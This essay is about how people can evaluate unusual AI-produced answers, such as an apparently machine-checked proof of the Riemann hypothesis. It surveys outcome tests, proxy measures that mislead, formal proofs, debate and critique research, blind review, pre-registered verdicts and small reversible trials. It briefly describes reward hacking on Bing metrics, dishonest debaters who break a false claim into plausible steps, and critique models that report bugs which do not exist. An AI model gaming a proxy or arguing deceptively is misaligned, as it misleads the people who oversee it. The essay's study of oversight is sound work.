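Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run and that the comparison tool confirmed the statements. The result therefore no longer depends on a single check of one enormous file, although the two proofs share their main ideas.

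Readable accounts are less complete. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of its key arithmetic bound. *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* (srednja.hr) reports that a team in Zagreb used its own AI platform to turn the Lean proof into an article. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (Root.cz) describes two more accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. It says that AI did much of the writing and that no full independent human review had taken place.

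The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann Hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from a "pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard lists the conditions as publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), but wrote that the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It said that its rules rest on correctness and on the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and it saw no reason to hurry.

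The institute is not doubting the proof. It is asking for something that Lean does not provide.

### Outcome tests by field

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof completely once somebody has stated the theorem. Other fields can test outcomes, but those tests are slower or less conclusive.

| Field | Outcome test | Delay and cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Final result, or thousands of simulated games from the disputed position | Minutes to days, cheap | A strong player can win despite a bad move, and the simulating program may have a blind spot |
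| Code | Running tests, or proving a stated property | Seconds to days, usually cheap | Weak tests pass wrong programs, and narrow tests fail correct ones |
| Mathematics | Machine-checked proof, or direct calculation for some counterexamples | Minutes to days once the formal proof exists, which may take years to write | The formal statement may not be the intended theorem |
| Engineering | Building and measuring a prototype | Weeks to years, sometimes very expensive | It may work only in the conditions of the test |
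| Medicine | Prospective trial, preferably randomised, that measures patients' health | Months to years, expensive | A measurement may improve while patients do not |
| Laboratory science | Making the material, or repeating the experiment elsewhere | Days to years | Researchers may misread the measurement, or repeat the method badly |
| Policy and long-range advice | Comparing places that adopted the advice with similar places that did not | Years to decades, and often impossible | Other causes and luck can decide the outcome |

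In the top rows of the table, developers can test every answer and train a system on the results. In the bottom row, there may be only one outcome, and it may come long after the decision. An adviser who gives a plan a 70% chance of success should expect three in ten such plans to fail, so one failure is very weak evidence that the advice was bad.

Getting results late is worse when people can't undo the decision. If an AI system recommended an unfamiliar way to run a country's power grid, trying it nationwide would be a conclusive test, but a failure could cause permanent harm.

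### Where passing a test is not enough

Most tests measure a substitute for what people want. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because people with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo and reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

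Commercial measures can fail in the same way. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug in the Bing search engine that made its results much worse but raised searches per person by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People were searching again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and were clicking on more advertisements. An AI system trained to raise either number would learn to give bad results, a form of reward hacking.

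A formal proof avoids this problem only for the property someone has written down. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The converted program passed the existing tests. The system also proved that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Only the tests or another theorem could show that the program makes files smaller.

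Writing the goal down can itself expose mistakes. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that AI agents wrote specifications for three existing programs, proved more than 1,200 theorems about them and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The agents chose the specifications almost without human help, so someone who knows drones would still have to judge whether they had covered the dangerous cases. (This is the developer's own account.)

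A correct theorem can also come with a wrong explanation. The Indian Express mentions a preprint arguing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, the theorem could still be true, because Lean checked a valid proof of it, but a mathematician who wanted to reuse a step from the paper would have no assurance that the step was sound.

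How much it matters that people understand a proof depends on what they use it for. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or a version of it. Those that need only the newly proved versions now hold, whether or not anyone understands the proof. A proof that nobody understands is much less useful to mathematicians who want to learn how primes work or attack the next problem. The Week quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering.

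Formal checking can help people understand an argument. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, once asked the Lean community to check one of his own theorems that he wasn't sure about. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating a "thick jungle". The team worked through the proof by hand and had to decide how to organise it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists, including Commelin, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

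### Debate, critiques and checkable parts

Where no quick outcome test exists, researchers have looked for ways to make a person's judgement more accurate. One is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy, whereas persuasive advisers who argued for one side without an opponent reduced it. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story, which gave the judges a kind of reliable evidence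 that is not available for an unusual Go move or policy proposal.

Later results are more modest. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only on tasks like Khan's, where the debaters had information the judge lacked. Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated that weaker models overseeing models 400 Elo points stronger would succeed in 52% of cases with debate and in about 10% when they had to detect a flaw hidden in a program. In chess, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%.

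Critiques are simpler, because a model only has to point out possible faults in an answer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to review programs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Invented faults are especially dangerous when an answer is unusual, because an expert who already distrusts it may accept a plausible objection without checking. A fairer procedure would also ask the model for the best defence of the answer, and ask the expert to verify any specific fault before rejecting the answer.

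A third approach is to break an answer into parts that people can check separately. For example, a specialist in one area can try to prove one of the 13 hypotheses in Rubinstein's draft without judging the whole strange argument, and anyone can see which parts are still missing. Splitting up an answer also limits the damage from an error in one part. When a sign error turned up in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, the company withdrew that paper and the two that depended on it, and left the other 719 in place.

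But a wrong argument can also have parts that all look acceptable. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into so many steps that the honest opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed debate rules under which an honest debater could win without doing far more work than the opponent. They proved this only for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. If an expert can't find a fault in a long AI-written argument, that is therefore some evidence for the argument, but how much depends on whether the expert could have found a fault if there was one.

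Lean is the extreme case of decomposition, since it reduces a proof to steps so small that a simple program can check each one.

### Blind review and verdicts recorded in advance

Hiding the source of an answer removes one reason for misjudging it. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had two groups of reviewers assess the same papers for a computer science conference, and only one group could see the authors' names. Seeing the names raised the odds of a reviewer recommending a paper by about 60% if it had a famous author, and roughly doubled them if an author worked at a leading company. An organisation could hide sources in the same way by mixing AI and human answers and removing the labels. Reviewers may still recognise an AI system's style, however, and removing the labels does not stop them from marking an answer down because it is unusual.

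Recording an expert's verdict before the outcome is known makes the error rate measurable, though it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. A record is needed because people often misremember their earlier judgements. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities to events they believed had happened.

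A useful record of an expert's judgement includes the date, the exact claim, the expert's probability that it is correct, the reason for any objection and the evidence that would settle the matter. The probability matters because an expert who calls 100 odd answers "90% likely to be wrong" should be mistaken about ten of them. If the record shows only that the expert rejected the answers, those ten look like blunders. The reason matters because an expert can be right that a step fails but wrong about the conclusion, as the dispute over Connes's conjecture showed.

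Recording plans in advance has already changed what scientists publish. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the result. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but a gap that large probably also reflects selective reporting.

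Public forecasts about AI systems leave a similar record. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that Terence Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis and predicted further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof about five weeks later. The report is second-hand, and Tao's remark was a forecast rather than a false rejection, because he had no proof to judge. The date matters because the same remark would sound foolish if someone repeated it as a reaction to the proof.

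### Small reversible trials

Experts can sometimes test an unusual answer by trying it on a small scale, where they can stop if it goes badly. Software companies do this routinely by showing a change to a random fraction of users. Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested this way at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Their proposers presumably expected them to work, so the company learned a good deal from even short trials that it had not learned from expert opinion.

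Governments can also run randomised experiments when they can't reach everyone at once. In 1997 Mexico launched Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. In 1998 the government began payments in 320 randomly chosen villages and made 186 others wait, so that researchers could compare the two groups. School enrolment rose, especially among girls who had just finished primary school. The families who waited missed some payments, but the government would have had to stagger the programme anyway.

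A trial protects people only if it is small and reversible. Users who dislike a new website can return to the old one, but a self-replicating organism released in one valley can spread to the next. A short trial may also miss slow effects, as Microsoft would have with Bing if it had looked only at revenue. Before a trial starts, the people running it should decide what result would make them stop, and who has the authority to stop it if the expert who objected turns out to be right.
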